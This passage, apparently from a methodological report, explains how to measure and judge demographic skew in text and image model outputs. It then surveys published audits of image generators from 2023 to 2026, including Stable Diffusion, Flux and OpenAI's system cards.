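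If a model shows too many members of a group by one reference and too few by another, the auditor should report both gaps and not average them. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's images of teachers, averaging would give a 7-point shortfall of women, which isn't the model's distance from either reference.

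## Turning counts into a measure and a verdict

Labelling leaves the auditor with a count for each group. The next step is to turn those counts into a figure that others can compare and a verdict that they can check. Suppose the reference distribution for four groups is 60%, 15%, 15% and 10%, and a model's outputs for one prompt look like this:

| Group | Reference | Outputs | Difference | Outputs ÷ reference |
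|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | +30 points | 1.5 |
| B | 15% | 0% | −15 points | 0 |
| C | 15% | 5% | −10 points | 0.33 |
| D | 10% | 5% | −5 points | 0.5 |

### Distance from the reference

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, here (30 + 15 + 10 + 5)/2, or 30 points. At least 30 of every 100 outputs would have to show someone from a different group for the shares to match the reference. With only two groups, the distance is the absolute difference in either group's share.

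*Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) converts this distance into an equivalent sample size, the size of a random survey with the same margin of error. A distance of 30 points corresponds to a survey of about 11 people. The comparison describes only the size of the gap, because surveying more people reduces sampling error, but generating more outputs does not reduce a model's skew.

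The same paper also gives the largest error in any one category, since a small overall distance can hide a gap in a single group. But that error cannot exceed the total variation distance, so both figures are small when a small group disappears. If a group with a 3% reference share never appears, and the outputs otherwise match, both are 3 points. The ratio in the last column of the table would be zero, which makes the absence obvious.

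### Concentration

The top-1 share is the share of the most common group, here 90% in the outputs and 60% in the reference. Entropy takes all the groups into account. To calculate it, the auditor multiplies each share by the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by that share, then adds up the results. Entropy is 0 bits when every output shows the same group. It is highest when all groups are equally common, reaching 1 bit for two groups and 2 bits for four.

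The reference has an entropy of 1.60 bits, and the outputs have 0.57 bits. Raising 2 to the power of each entropy gives the equivalent number of equally common groups, which is about three for the reference and one and a half for the outputs.

Van der Linden and colleagues used both measures to identify modal generation, in which nearly every output for a prompt shows the same group. They compared each occupation's entropy with that of its actual workforce. This comparison matters because low entropy is accurate for an occupation that is 95% women.

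Entropy and top-1 share don't depend on which group is the most common. If a model swapped the shares of groups A and B, giving 15%, 60%, 15% and 10%, both measures would match the reference exactly, but the total variation distance would be 45 points. Yin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the colours of objects generated by a slow image model and a faster replacement. In 67 of 1,152 comparisons, entropy (scaled from 0 to 1) changed by at most 0.05 while the total variation distance was at least 30 points, though some of that distance was sampling noise.

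### Kullback–Leibler divergence

Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the average log ratio between two distributions, and its value depends on which one comes first. With the outputs first, the auditor multiplies each output share by log₂(output share / reference share) and adds the results, which gives 0.40 bits. With the reference first, the formula divides group B's 15% reference share by its output share of zero, so the divergence is infinite.

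An infinite result shows that a group is missing, but it can't be averaged or ranked. Auditors often avoid it by adding a small amount to every count, but the result then depends on how much they add. With 100 outputs, adding half an output to each group gives 0.71 bits, while adding a hundredth of an output gives 1.57 bits.

Even a finite divergence can be unstable when a group is rare. Wei and colleagues compared the ages of people in pictures generated by the image model Flux with those of the world population. The Kullback–Leibler divergence was 0.86, with a 95% interval from 0.70 to 4.44. The total variation distance for the same pictures was more stable, at 40 points with an interval from 37 to 42.

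Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the infinity by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. It is the same in both directions and can't exceed 1 bit:

| Measure | Exact match | Outputs 90/0/5/5 | Outputs 15/60/15/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0 points | 30 points | 45 points |
| Top-1 share | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Entropy | 1.60 bits | 0.57 bits | 1.60 bits |
| Divergence, outputs first | 0 bits | 0.40 bits | 0.90 bits |
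| Divergence, reference first | 0 bits | infinite | 0.90 bits |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0 bits | 0.12 bits | 0.21 bits |

Total variation distance is the best main figure for most audits because readers can interpret it without knowing information theory. The top-1 share or entropy should accompany it to show how varied the outputs are.

### What a pooled average hides

A pooled share can hide complete segregation, as the temperature examples showed. If every nurse is a woman and every engineer is a man, a pooled set with equal numbers of nurses and engineers is zero percentage points from equal shares and has the maximum entropy of 1 bit. But each occupation on its own is 50 points from equal shares and has zero entropy. An auditor should therefore calculate the distance from equal shares for each occupation before averaging.

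Measuring one attribute at a time can hide stereotyping in how attributes are combined. If half of the lawyers a model depicts are women and half are White, both shares may match the reference even though all the women are White and none of the men are. The auditor can detect this by treating each combination of gender and race as its own group.

Williams and colleagues show how far the two kinds of result can diverge in simulated survey answers. A model trained on posts by members of each group matched the answers to individual questions better than a model that received only a description of the group. But it was worse at reproducing which answers go together. Its correlation with the real pattern was 0.09, while the description-only model's was 0.16. For comparison, they shuffled the real answers, which gave a correlation near 0, and compared two random halves of the real respondents,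 which gave 0.999. Both models therefore scored much closer to the shuffled answers than to the real respondents.

### Shift and exaggeration

A list of distances for 40 occupations doesn't show whether they follow a pattern. A regression across occupations can separate a shift, which is a group's over- or underrepresentation in every occupation, from exaggeration, which widens differences that already exist. In its simplest form, the regression is

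log-odds of output share = *α* + *β* × log-odds of reference share

The intercept *α* measures shift and the slope *β* measures exaggeration. If *α* is 0 and *β* is 1, the outputs match the reference. In this table, a shift halves the odds of a woman in every occupation, and exaggeration means a slope of 2:

| Women in the workforce | Shift only | Exaggeration only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 6% | 3% |
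| 50% | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 67% | 94% | 89% |

With exaggeration only, the average share of women is still 50%, so a pooled figure would not show it. When women are also underrepresented overall, the two effects reinforce each other in the mostly male occupation and partly cancel in the mostly female one. Kay and colleagues found this combination in image search results, with an intercept of −0.26. They used the intercept to estimate that women make up about 45% of the results for an evenly split occupation, with a 95% interval from 39% to 48%.

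Readers have to check the scale before comparing slopes between studies. Kay and colleagues and van der Linden and colleagues regress on the workforce share rather than its log-odds. Their raw slopes don't equal 1 when outputs match the workforce, so van der Linden and colleagues convert them into deviations from a perfect match.

The size of the shift also depends on where the auditor measures it. The equation above measures it at an occupation that is 50% women. Van der Linden and colleagues measure it at each group's median occupation, which is about 36% women, to avoid extrapolating beyond the bulk of their data. With a slope of 2 and no shift at 50%, the model would draw 24% women for an occupation that is 36% women. The same outputs would show no shift by the first method and a shortfall of 12 percentage points in the share of women by the second.

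Van der Linden and colleagues point out, about Black workers in their audit, that a low slope can look like progress against stereotypes when a group is nearly absent from the outputs. Suppose a group has 5%, 10% and 20% of the jobs in three occupations and 0.5%, 1% and 2% of the outputs. A line fitted to the shares has a slope of only 0.1, which looks like a large reduction in the differences between occupations. On the log-odds scale, the slope is about 0.9 and the intercept is strongly negative, so the main problem is a shift, meaning that the group's odds are lower by a similar factor in all three occupations.

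Uncertainty in these estimates depends mostly on the number of occupations, not the number of outputs. Van der Linden and colleagues used two regressions to estimate the intercept for women in GPT-4's personas. An ordinary logistic regression gave a standard error of 0.226. The robust regression they treat as their main result gave nearly the same intercept but a standard error of 0.006, about what one would expect if each of the 410,000 personas were independent evidence. With the larger standard error, the 95% interval for the shift of roughly 11 points towards women runs from about 0 to 22 points.

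### Small samples inflate distances

Distances can't be negative, so random errors in either direction push the average above zero. A model perfectly balanced between two groups will average 8.8 points away from equal shares with 20 outputs and 4.0 with 100. The inflation is worse with more groups; a model that matched the 60/15/15/10 reference exactly would average about 13 points away from it with 20 outputs and 6 with 100.

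Small samples also make outputs look less varied than they are. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) restates a classical result that entropy estimated from *n* outputs in *r* groups is too low by about (*r* − 1)/(2*n*) nats when *n* is large. One nat is 1.44 bits, so with four groups the shortfall is about 0.11 bits at 20 outputs and 0.02 at 100. Small samples also make the top-1 share too high. With 20 outputs, a balanced model with two groups averages 58.8% instead of 50%.

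Yin and colleagues estimate how much distance chance alone would produce and subtract it. They repeatedly draw two samples from one model's labels, measure the distance between them, and use the average distance as the noise floor. They keep negative results, because replacing them with zero would again inflate the average over prompts. If the reference is a fixed set of shares, the auditor can instead simulate thousands of samples from those shares and measure each sample's distance from the reference.

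In simulations with 11 colours and 64 outputs per model, two identical models appeared to be 20 points apart on average. Subtracting the floor cut that to 0.8 points, but confidence intervals around the corrected distance still excluded zero in 56% of comparisons, when the rate should have been 5%. The uncorrected distance gave a false alarm 98% of the time.

Cross-fitting solves this problem. The auditor splits the outputs in half, uses the first half to see which groups are too common or too rare, and then uses the second half to measure the gaps in those directions. The auditor then swaps the halves and averages the two results. If group A looked too common in the first half only by chance, it is as likely to fall below its expected share in the second half as above it, so the error averages out. In the simulations, the false-alarm rate fell to 5.2%. The method detected a true 15-point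 distance 92% of the time with 64 outputs, but only 31% of the time with eight.

Subtracting the noise floor can overcorrect when the skew is large. If the model's true shares are 90/0/5/5, a sample of 20 outputs will overstate the true 30-point distance by less than a point on average, because chance rarely reverses the direction of such large gaps. Subtracting the 13-point floor would leave only about 17 points. An auditor should report the uncorrected distance next to the noise floor, and use cross-fitting to test whether a small distance is real.

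The difference between these methods affects one of Yin and colleagues' results. Using 32 occupation prompts, they measured how far perceived skin tones shifted when faster versions replaced Stable Diffusion XL. After subtracting the floor, the distance was 11.1 points for the Turbo version (95% interval 7.2 to 15.2) and 3.8 for the LCM version (0.8 to 6.9). The Turbo result is far enough from zero to be convincing, but the LCM result is not, given how often intervals of this kind exclude zero by chance.

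### How people are portrayed

The gap in smiling that *The Digital Mirror* found between women and men appears whether or not a model draws similar numbers of each. Its percentages imply that the image model Ideogram drew 153 women and 138 men. Among them, 74.5% of the women and 33.3% of the men smiled. DALL·E 3 drew 39 women and 272 men, yet the gap was almost the same, with 66.7% of the women and 27.6% of the men smiling.

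The simplest portrayal measure is a difference between groups, such as this 41-point gap in smiling. Its precision depends largely on the size of the smaller group, so the 95% margin is about ±10 points for Ideogram but ±16 for DALL·E 3, which drew so few women. The auditor should also compare people in the same occupation. If a model draws mostly female nurses and mostly male soldiers, and nurses of both genders smile more than soldiers, the pooled gap will partly reflect the difference between jobs.

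Age is easier to measure because official statistics provide a reference. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that online media and language models represent women as younger than men across occupations, although US census data show no systematic age difference in the workforce. Walsh reports for the University of California that in nearly 40,000 résumés written by ChatGPT, the women were 1.6 years younger than the men and had less work experience.

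Status is harder to measure directly. In text, an auditor can compare job titles, years of experience or, as van der Linden and colleagues did, salaries. For images, Kay and colleagues asked at least three people to rate each one on eight adjectives, including "professional", "competent" and "provocative", because people had found it too difficult to supply their own. Raters judged people whose gender matched the majority in their occupation to be more professional and competent, and less inappropriate. Kay and colleagues call an extreme case the "sexy construction worker problem", after search results that showed women in sexualised costumes who almost certainly weren't construction workers.

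The raters' own stereotypes could explain some of the difference. Questions about visible facts, such as whether the person is using a tool or looking at the camera, are less affected by this bias. But a fixed list of questions can miss differences that nobody thought to ask about. *Strike a POSE* instead uses an open vocabulary to compare pictures of men and women in the same role. Across several models, the men were more often doing the work and the women were more often on display.

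Sentiment scores measure how positive or negative a text description is, so they can miss stereotypes expressed in kind language, as *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026) argues about older characters in generated stories. A story can describe an older woman warmly while making her depend on others to solve her problems. An auditor can record who resolves the central conflict in each story, then compare the share of older characters who do so with the share of younger characters.

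Two other measures deal with repetition. Marked words appear unusually often in descriptions of one group compared with a default group, and semantic diversity is how much the descriptions differ in meaning. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) used both on self-descriptions that language models wrote in the role of different people. The descriptions for nonbinary people had more marked words and were less varied, while those for men were among the most varied. A model could describe every group flatteringly and still write nearly the same description for every member of some groups.

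### From a measure to a verdict

A significance test shows whether a gap is likely to be real, but not whether it is large enough to matter. Wei and colleagues compared the gender, race and age shares in images from eight models with those of the world population, and 23 of the 24 comparisons were statistically significant. To reach a verdict, an auditor also needs a tolerance, the largest gap they will accept.

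Rahman and colleagues call a claim of fairness "supported" if the whole interval is within the tolerance, "violated" if the whole interval is above it, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

The auditor has to choose the tolerance before seeing the results. For Flux's gender shares, Wei and colleagues' interval runs from 11 to 16 points. The verdict would be "violated" with a tolerance of 10 points, "inconclusive" with 15 and "supported" with 20.

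To allow for picking the worst of several settings, Rahman and colleagues use a bound that works for any share, or any average of scores between 0 and 1. With *N* independent outputs at a setting, Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of an error larger than *ε* is at most 2e^(−2*Nε*²). With *K* settings, the chance of such an error at any of them is at most *K* times as large. Setting that total equal to *α*, the error rate the auditor will accept, gives

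*ε* = √(ln(2*K*/*α*) / (2*N*))

The worst true gap then lies within *ε* of the worst measured gap with probability at least 1 − *α*. The auditor can reuse the same seeds at every setting, because adding up the chances of error doesn't require the settings to be independent of each other. For *α* = 0.05, the margins are:

| Outputs per setting | 1 setting | 5 settings | 20 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
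| 100 | ±14 points | ±16 points | ±18 points |
| 400 | ±7 points | ±8 points | ±9 points |
| 1,060 | ±4 points | ±5 points | ±6 points |

Testing more settings widens the margin only slightly, but each setting needs its own *N* outputs. Suppose group A's worst gap across five settings is 30 points, as in the example, and the tolerance is 10. With 100 outputs per setting, the interval is 14 to 46 points and the verdict is "violated". With 20 outputs per setting, the interval is 0 to 66 points and the verdict is "inconclusive".

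These margins apply to one group's share. The total variation distance is the largest gap in combined share for any combination of groups, and four groups can be divided into two sets in seven ways. An auditor who wants a margin for that distance can therefore replace *K* with 7*K*, which widens the margin from ±16 points to ±19.

The sample has to be large enough for every verdict to be possible. With 100 outputs at each of five settings and a tolerance of 10 points, even a measured gap of zero has an interval reaching 16 points, so no model could pass. With 400 outputs per setting, a model passes only if its worst measured gap is below 2 points. A perfectly balanced model would pass only about once in 20 attempts if each setting had fresh seeds. About 1,060 outputs per setting would give that model a good chance of passing.

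The bound is conservative because it holds however the scores vary. For simple counts, an auditor can instead calculate a 99% Wilson interval at each of the five settings, which gives 95% confidence overall. Reaching ±5 points then takes about 660 outputs per setting instead of 1,060.

Neither method accounts for labelling errors. In Yin and colleagues' simulations, a labeller whose error rate was 5 percentage points higher on one model's pictures created a false shift of 3.1 points, and a 10-point difference created one of 6.4 points. The auditor should correct for such errors first or widen the interval to allow for them.

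### Predicting scores without generating pictures

Testing five settings with 1,060 pictures each takes 5,300 pictures for a single prompt. Rahman and colleagues' small predictive model, or surrogate, is meant to reduce the number of pictures needed. They call it a causal abstraction, meaning a simplified model that gives the same answer as the full one to a particular question. Here the question is how the pictures' masculinity scores would change if the auditor set a different guidance scale.

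Researchers ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 50 steps and had CLIP score the unfinished picture at each step from 0 (feminine) to 1 (masculine), so each run produced a series of scores. They then trained a small transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to predict the next score from the guidance scale, the step and up to 25 of the most recent scores. To audit a new guidance scale, the auditor gives the transformer starting scores and has it predict the rest of each series.

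A single score leaves out most of what is in a picture. Rahman and colleagues found pairs of runs whose scores were almost identical partway through but ended nearly as far apart as the scoring range allows. The surrogate therefore can't predict what a particular seed will produce. They prove that it can still give the right distribution over many seeds if it has accurately learned the distribution of the score series. The proof relies on the auditor choosing the guidance scale, so no hidden factor can influence both the guidance scale and the scores.

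They tested the surrogate on three prompts at eight guidance scales that were not in its training data. In 18 of the 24 combinations, its error was within the range that resampling the real scores would produce by chance. This standard is lenient because each combination had only 200 real pictures for comparison. One combination that passed, for the scientist prompt, had an average error of 0.07, larger than the ±0.05 margin in their verdicts.

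Errors of that size wouldn't change the "violated" verdicts for lawyers and librarians on the standard model, but they could easily change a verdict closer to the tolerance. The average score also differs from a group share, because a set in which everyone looks androgynous would average 0.5, the same as a set that is half men and half women.

The method could be useful when a company won't let outsiders run its model. In Rahman and colleagues' scheme, the company supplies records of its runs, including the prompts, seeds and settings. The auditor checks these records and trains the surrogate. The auditor should choose the seeds, since a company that chose its own could submit only the most balanced runs.

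### What to disclose

Someone repeating an audit needs to know every choice that could change the result:

| Part of the audit | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| System | Model and version, type of access (weights, API or product), dates, and any known system prompt or prompt rewriting |
| Prompts | Exact wording and language, how the auditor selected the roles, and whether each request had a fresh context |
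| Settings | Temperature and truncation for text; guidance scale, sampler, steps and resolution for images; seeds; and which values were defaults |
| Outputs | Number per prompt and setting, batch size, refusals, failures and replacements |
| Labels | Categories, labeller and version, the exact question it received, error rates by group, and the number of unclear cases |
| Reference | Source, year, country, category codes, and whether it is a baseline or a target |
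| Measure | Formula, units, direction of any divergence, any amount added to zero counts, noise floor, and where a regression measures shift |
| Verdict | Tolerance, confidence level, interval method, number of settings and tests, and any changes to the plan |
| Data | Counts for every prompt and setting, individual labels, code and, where possible, the outputs themselves |

The auditor should make as many of these choices as possible in advance. Before expanding their study, Yin and colleagues fixed the seeds, the labeller's questions, the model configurations, the main outcomes and the rules for handling failures.

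Publishing the outputs matters most for commercial models, because providers can withdraw them. Van der Linden and colleagues released their prompt, analysis scripts and raw personas. Providers have since retired some of the model versions tested in the study, so nobody can rerun the prompt on those versions, but anyone can still relabel the published personas or apply a different measure to them.

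## What audits of image models have found

Audits published in 2023 gave image generators a reputation for drawing white men by default and exaggerating stereotypes about jobs. Later audits supported much of that but also found large differences between models and between kinds of prompt. There is much less evidence about the commercial systems people use now.

### The audits of 2023

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi and colleagues (2023) gave Stable Diffusion simple prompts that named a trait or an occupation. According to Naik and Nushi's summary, the images amplified stereotypes, and those generated from prompts naming a social group sometimes linked the group to poverty or malnourishment, even after careful rewording of the prompts. Luccioni and colleagues audited portraits for 150 occupations, clustering the images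 instead of labelling the people in them. Gupta and Brown cite this audit for "pervasive male and white dominance".

Naik and Nushi's own results were more mixed. They collected 50 pictures of people per prompt from DALL-E 2 and an early version of Stable Diffusion, had three crowdworkers label each picture, and compared each group's share of the pictures with US workforce statistics. For the prompt "person", 70% of DALL-E 2's pictures showed men, but 66% of Stable Diffusion's showed women.

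In pictures of 43 occupations by DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, the share of women broadly followed their share of the workforce, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. But the share of women was within five percentage points of the official workforce figure for only eight occupations in DALL-E 2 and seven in Stable Diffusion. DALL-E 2 drew almost no women as CEOs or programmers, while Stable Diffusion drew too many as pilots and police officers compared with the workforce.

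The results on race also show more than a tendency to draw white people by default. DALL-E 2 drew no Black people for 72% of the occupations, and Stable Diffusion drew none for 37%. (With 50 pictures, a count of zero is compatible with a true share of up to about 6%.) But both models drew far too few white people as housekeepers and childcare workers, which looks more like a stereotype about who does domestic work.

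### Everyday activities, places and objects

Girrbach and colleagues tested a much wider range of prompts. They used 1,405 activities that US crowdworkers had reported doing, 737 kinds of place, 500 common objects and all 575 occupations on an official US list. Typical prompts put "a person" in a place, next to an object or in a job. They tested five models, which were Flux, its faster version Flux-Schnell, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 3.5 Medium and 3 Medium. They generated 200 pictures per prompt with each model, or 3,217,000 in total, and kept 2,293,295 after filtering.

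Men outnumbered women overall, but the balance varied greatly with the type of prompt. Most occupation prompts produced almost only men, and prompts about places also produced far more men than women. Results for activities were more evenly spread, and those for objects peaked at about 40% women. An audit that covers only occupations therefore tests these models where their output is most skewed.

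The table gives the share of women for some of the most lopsided topics, averaged over the five models:

| Kind of prompt | Mostly women | Mostly men |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | Baby care 88%, crafts 85%, shopping 83% | Football 2%, car maintenance 8%, computer games 9% |
| Places | Schools 68%, childcare 60% | Car-related places 7%, shipping 10% |
| Objects | Underwear and swimwear 83%, jewellery 77% | Metal objects 21%, vehicles 26% |
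| Occupations | Nursing 96%, veterinary work 90% | Construction 1%, rail work 1% |

Some results don't fit familiar stereotypes. Women are about 40% of US dentists, but three of the five models drew dentists mostly as women. Prompts about musical instruments produced only 27% women, although people associate some instruments, such as the flute, with women. A few of the prompts weren't gender-neutral. One group mentioned a son, and 98% of its pictures showed men.

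Girrbach and colleagues looked more closely at household chores and at activities related to paid work or money:

| Household activity | Women | Work or money | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | 68% | Teaching | 63% |
| Washing dishes | 66% | Working with animals | 62% |
| Making the bed | 65% | Writing | 59% |
| Cleaning the bathroom | 62% | Applying for a job | 46% |
| Vacuuming and general cleaning | 56% | Job interviews | 41% |
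| Mowing the lawn | 15% | Regular work | 34% |
| Outdoor work on the house | 5% | Money in general | 24% |

The female majorities for indoor chores are modest, but they stand out because the models usually generate images of men. Women's share was about twice as high for washing dishes as for regular work. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Flux-Schnell generally showed more men doing chores than the other three models.

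These figures can't show whether the models exaggerate how couples divide housework today. Girrbach and colleagues used a 1989 study to classify chores as typically male or female, and they had no current statistics to compare with the pictures. They suspect the models exaggerate here too, but accept that they can show exaggeration numerically only for occupations.

For 365 of the occupations, they could compare the pictures with the US workforce. They counted a majority as amplified if the majority gender had a larger share of the pictures than of the jobs. Recalculated separately for male-majority and female-majority occupations, their results are:

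| Model | Male majorities amplified | Female majorities amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Flux | 86% | 61% |
| Flux-Schnell | 88% | 63% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 85% | 53% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 79% | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 82% | 41% |

Every model amplified male majorities more often than female ones. Guidance may contribute to this, since it can push pictures away from a female-leaning default. Girrbach and colleagues write that the Stable Diffusion models reduced female majorities more often than they amplified them, but their figures for 3.5 Large show slightly more amplification than reduction. A rise from 96% to 97% counts the same as one from 55% to 100%, so the count measures how often amplification occurs, not how large it is.

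The audit is large enough that the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance or a few unusual prompts. The ranking of prompts by share of women was also very similar across the five models. But all five are open models from only two developers, so their agreement is weak evidence about systems from Google or OpenAI.

### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown's comparison, published in September 2026, asks whether skew shrinks as developers replace their models. They generated 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations, half of them historically male and half historically female, and 76.4% of the pictures showed men. The averages for each model, from oldest to newest, were:

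| Model | Men in the pictures | Shortfall of women against the workforce | Distance from equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77% | 27 points | 28.9 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77% | 28 points | 31.5 points |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 81% | 31 points | 32.5 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70% | 20 points | 29.1 points |

(Their abstract gives a shortfall of 20 to 46 points, but the upper figure is for the historically female occupations alone.)

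The title *Newer Is Not Fairer* is accurate only if the reference is equal shares. The newest of the four models is no closer to equal shares than the oldest, but it comes closest of the four to the makeup of the workforce.

Nearly all the improvement from XL to 3 Medium came in the historically female occupations, where the share of men fell from 65.5% to 45.2%. Women were the majority in 3 Medium's pictures of seven of those ten occupations, which tends to bring the pictures closer to the workforce's gender split but can take them further from an even split. In the historically male occupations, men made up roughly 94% to 97% of the pictures in every generation. The skew worsened for pilots, from 80% to 88% men in the older models to 98% in the newest.

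The underrepresentation of women in images of historically female occupations is too large for sampling error to explain. Women hold 82% of US social work jobs but appeared in only 22% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures of social workers. They make up 92% of hair stylists but appeared in 31% of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures of that occupation.

The differences between generations are less certain because the study reused seeds, relied on one classifier and checked only 50 of the classifier's labels by hand. Classifier errors could more easily explain the 4-point rise from version 1.5 to XL than the 11-point fall from XL to 3 Medium. Gupta and Brown also ran all four models at 512 × 512 pixels and a guidance scale of 7.5, whereas Girrbach and colleagues generated their Stable Diffusion 3 Medium pictures at 1024 × 1024. Using the same settings for every model keeps the comparison consistent,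 but they may suit some models better than others.

None of the four is a current model. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium dates from 2024, and Gupta and Brown left out version 3.5 because their hardware couldn't run it.

Gupta and Brown also tested one commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-image-1, on 100 pictures. It drew a smaller share of men than the open models did for programmers (80%), firefighters (70%) and cleaners (65%), but all 20 of its construction workers were men. Gupta and Brown report 68.5% men overall, which can't be right for 100 pictures. Their figures for the five occupations average 70%, compared with about 84% for the open models.

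That gap probably overstates the difference. Gupta and Brown chose the five occupations because the open models had stereotyped them most, so almost any other model would tend to look better on them. Each occupation also had only 20 pictures, all from one prompt wording, so the margins of error are about 20 percentage points.

### Race, skin tone and country

Gupta and Brown's classifier labelled 59.1% of the people in their pictures as White. That share rose slightly across model generations, from 56.7% in version 1.5 to 62.0% in 3 Medium, even as the share of women improved. Gupta and Brown didn't compare these figures with the workforce, and differences in classifier error could matter for a change of only 5 points.

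In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) compared the racial makeup of generated pictures with public demographic statistics. Each prompt contained one of 50 places, 50 occupations or 50 surnames. Google's Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented White people more than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell did, and its skin tones were lighter and less varied. It also had the largest gap for Black people when the prompts used places or surnames. A surname can suggest race, so surname prompts test something different from "a photo of an engineer".

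Image models also seem to default to the United States when a prompt names no country. *Exposing Blindspots* tested five open models with prompts for pictures of food, buildings, clothes, people and other subjects, naming either one of six countries or none. Pictures with no country named were most like those for the United States, with a similarity score of 0.892 (95% interval 0.844 to 0.931). For comparison, the score between pictures for China and Korea was 0.888, and between those for Kenya and Nigeria it was 0.864. In all five models, the pictures for the United States and for no country also looked more modern than traditional.

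Naik and Nushi found much the same in 2023 with older models. The models' default pictures of events were closest to those for Australia, Germany and the United States, and furthest from those for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea. Both audits used English prompts, so the defaults could be different for prompts in Korean or Hindi. People were only one of the eight categories in *Exposing Blindspots*, so the similarity may come as much from houses and food as from faces.

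The same paper includes a smaller test of gender and skin tone across 12 occupations. Athletes, CEOs and police officers were mostly male, nurses and hairdressers were mostly female, and most occupations were depicted mainly with light-skinned people. Each model produced only ten pictures per occupation, so the test indicates the direction of any skew better than its size.

Some of its "neutral" wordings were also doubtful. The prompts for a fashion model included minimalist makeup and jewellery, which could easily have increased the share of women. In Girrbach and colleagues' audit, adding jewellery to prompts that named no occupation raised the share of women to 77%.

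### Commercial models in 2026

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* tested 1,600 images from each of two commercial models as they stood on 28 January 2026. For phrases such as "a person" and "an individual", Gemini Flash 2.5 Image produced 93.7% women, whereas GPT Image 1.5 produced 70.6% men. The Gemini result shows that image models don't always default to men, at least for prompts that don't mention a job.

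The two models' results were much closer on race and age. The classifier labelled 95.9% of the people in Gemini's pictures and 96.9% of those in GPT's as White. None of Gemini's 1,600 pictures showed anyone labelled Black or Asian, and none of GPT's showed anyone labelled Middle Eastern. The average apparent age was 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT, and neither model produced many children or old people.

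Skin tone complicates the racial result. Nearly 90% of the people in GPT's pictures had skin in the two lightest of the six Fitzpatrick categories, but Gemini's pictures included many medium tones, even though the classifier labeled almost everyone White. Human viewers might label some of these people differently. Makeup and warm lighting may also have darkened the measured tones, since Gemini's pictures showed mostly women, often with visible blush.

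*BAFIS* (2026) compared occupation prompts in English and German. Men made up more than 55% of the faces from Midjourney v6.1, Playground v2.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in both languages. DALL·E 3's faces were evenly split, and FLUX.1-dev produced more women than men. With German prompts that named the occupation directly, the male share exceeded 80% for Playground and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Grammatical gender may explain part of that, as with other translated prompts.

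*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) covers newer commercial systems, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 and Midjourney v8. It collected 1,900 pictures from each of 27 systems, for a total of 51,300. For 1,120 of each system's pictures, the prompt stated the person's sex and their ethnicity or nationality. That suits a study of how systems depict each group, but it leaves at most 780 pictures per system that can show whom the system depicts when the prompt omits one of those details.

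### What OpenAI has published

A developer can test its own system with the same filters and hidden instructions that users get, so its published results could fill some of these gaps. OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it releases with new models, have been inconsistent in reporting such results.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reported that pictures from an early trial mostly showed people who were white, young and female. ChatGPT rewrites users' requests before DALL·E 3 receives them, and OpenAI responded by tuning these rewrites to describe a wider range of people. It then scored how well the rewritten prompts met its own guidelines. The untuned version scored 60.8 and the released version 64.0. Adding a second rewriting step raised the score to 77.1, but OpenAI released the simpler version because of trade-offs with speed and user experience. The scores are meaningful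 only in comparison with one another, and they don't measure who appeared in the pictures.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) was much more informative. OpenAI ran prompts such as "a doctor" and "a happy person" 20 times each on DALL·E 3 and on its replacement, 4o image generation. For pictures of individuals, the results were:

| Measure | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
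| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Black people | 0% | 19% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts that produced more than one gender | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that produced more than one race | 52% | 85% |

The newer model did better on all of these measures, but the improvement on gender is smaller than it may look. If 4o had drawn 21% women for every prompt, about 99% of prompts would have produced both men and women in 20 pictures. Only 46% did, and the rest produced 20 people of the same gender, so women must have been concentrated in certain prompts.

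OpenAI also tested for the opposite failure, the kind that led Google to pause Gemini's pictures of people. For prompts such as "the founding fathers", the share of pictures with the expected attributes rose from 92% to 97%. OpenAI wrote that it had no single correct balance in mind. It did not report a reference distribution, the number of prompts or confidence intervals.

The next two reports with detailed image tests, OpenAI's April 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), contain no test of representation. Both concentrate on prompts designed to produce forbidden material, such as sexual or violent pictures. In the September test, an unsafe picture got through on 1.09% of prompts with the main model, down from 1.64% with Images 2.0.

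Those tests assess each picture separately, so they can't detect demographic skew. OpenAI may still measure representation internally, but outsiders can't tell from these cards whether the gains it reported in 2025 have lasted.

### Whether newer systems are less skewed

Published results for DALL·E 3 disagree on the gender balance of the people it generates, which makes it hard to draw conclusions by comparing separate audits. OpenAI's 2023 system card described the people the model generated by default as disproportionately female, while its 2025 addendum reported 86% men. *BAFIS* found an even split, and *The Digital Mirror* found 87% men.

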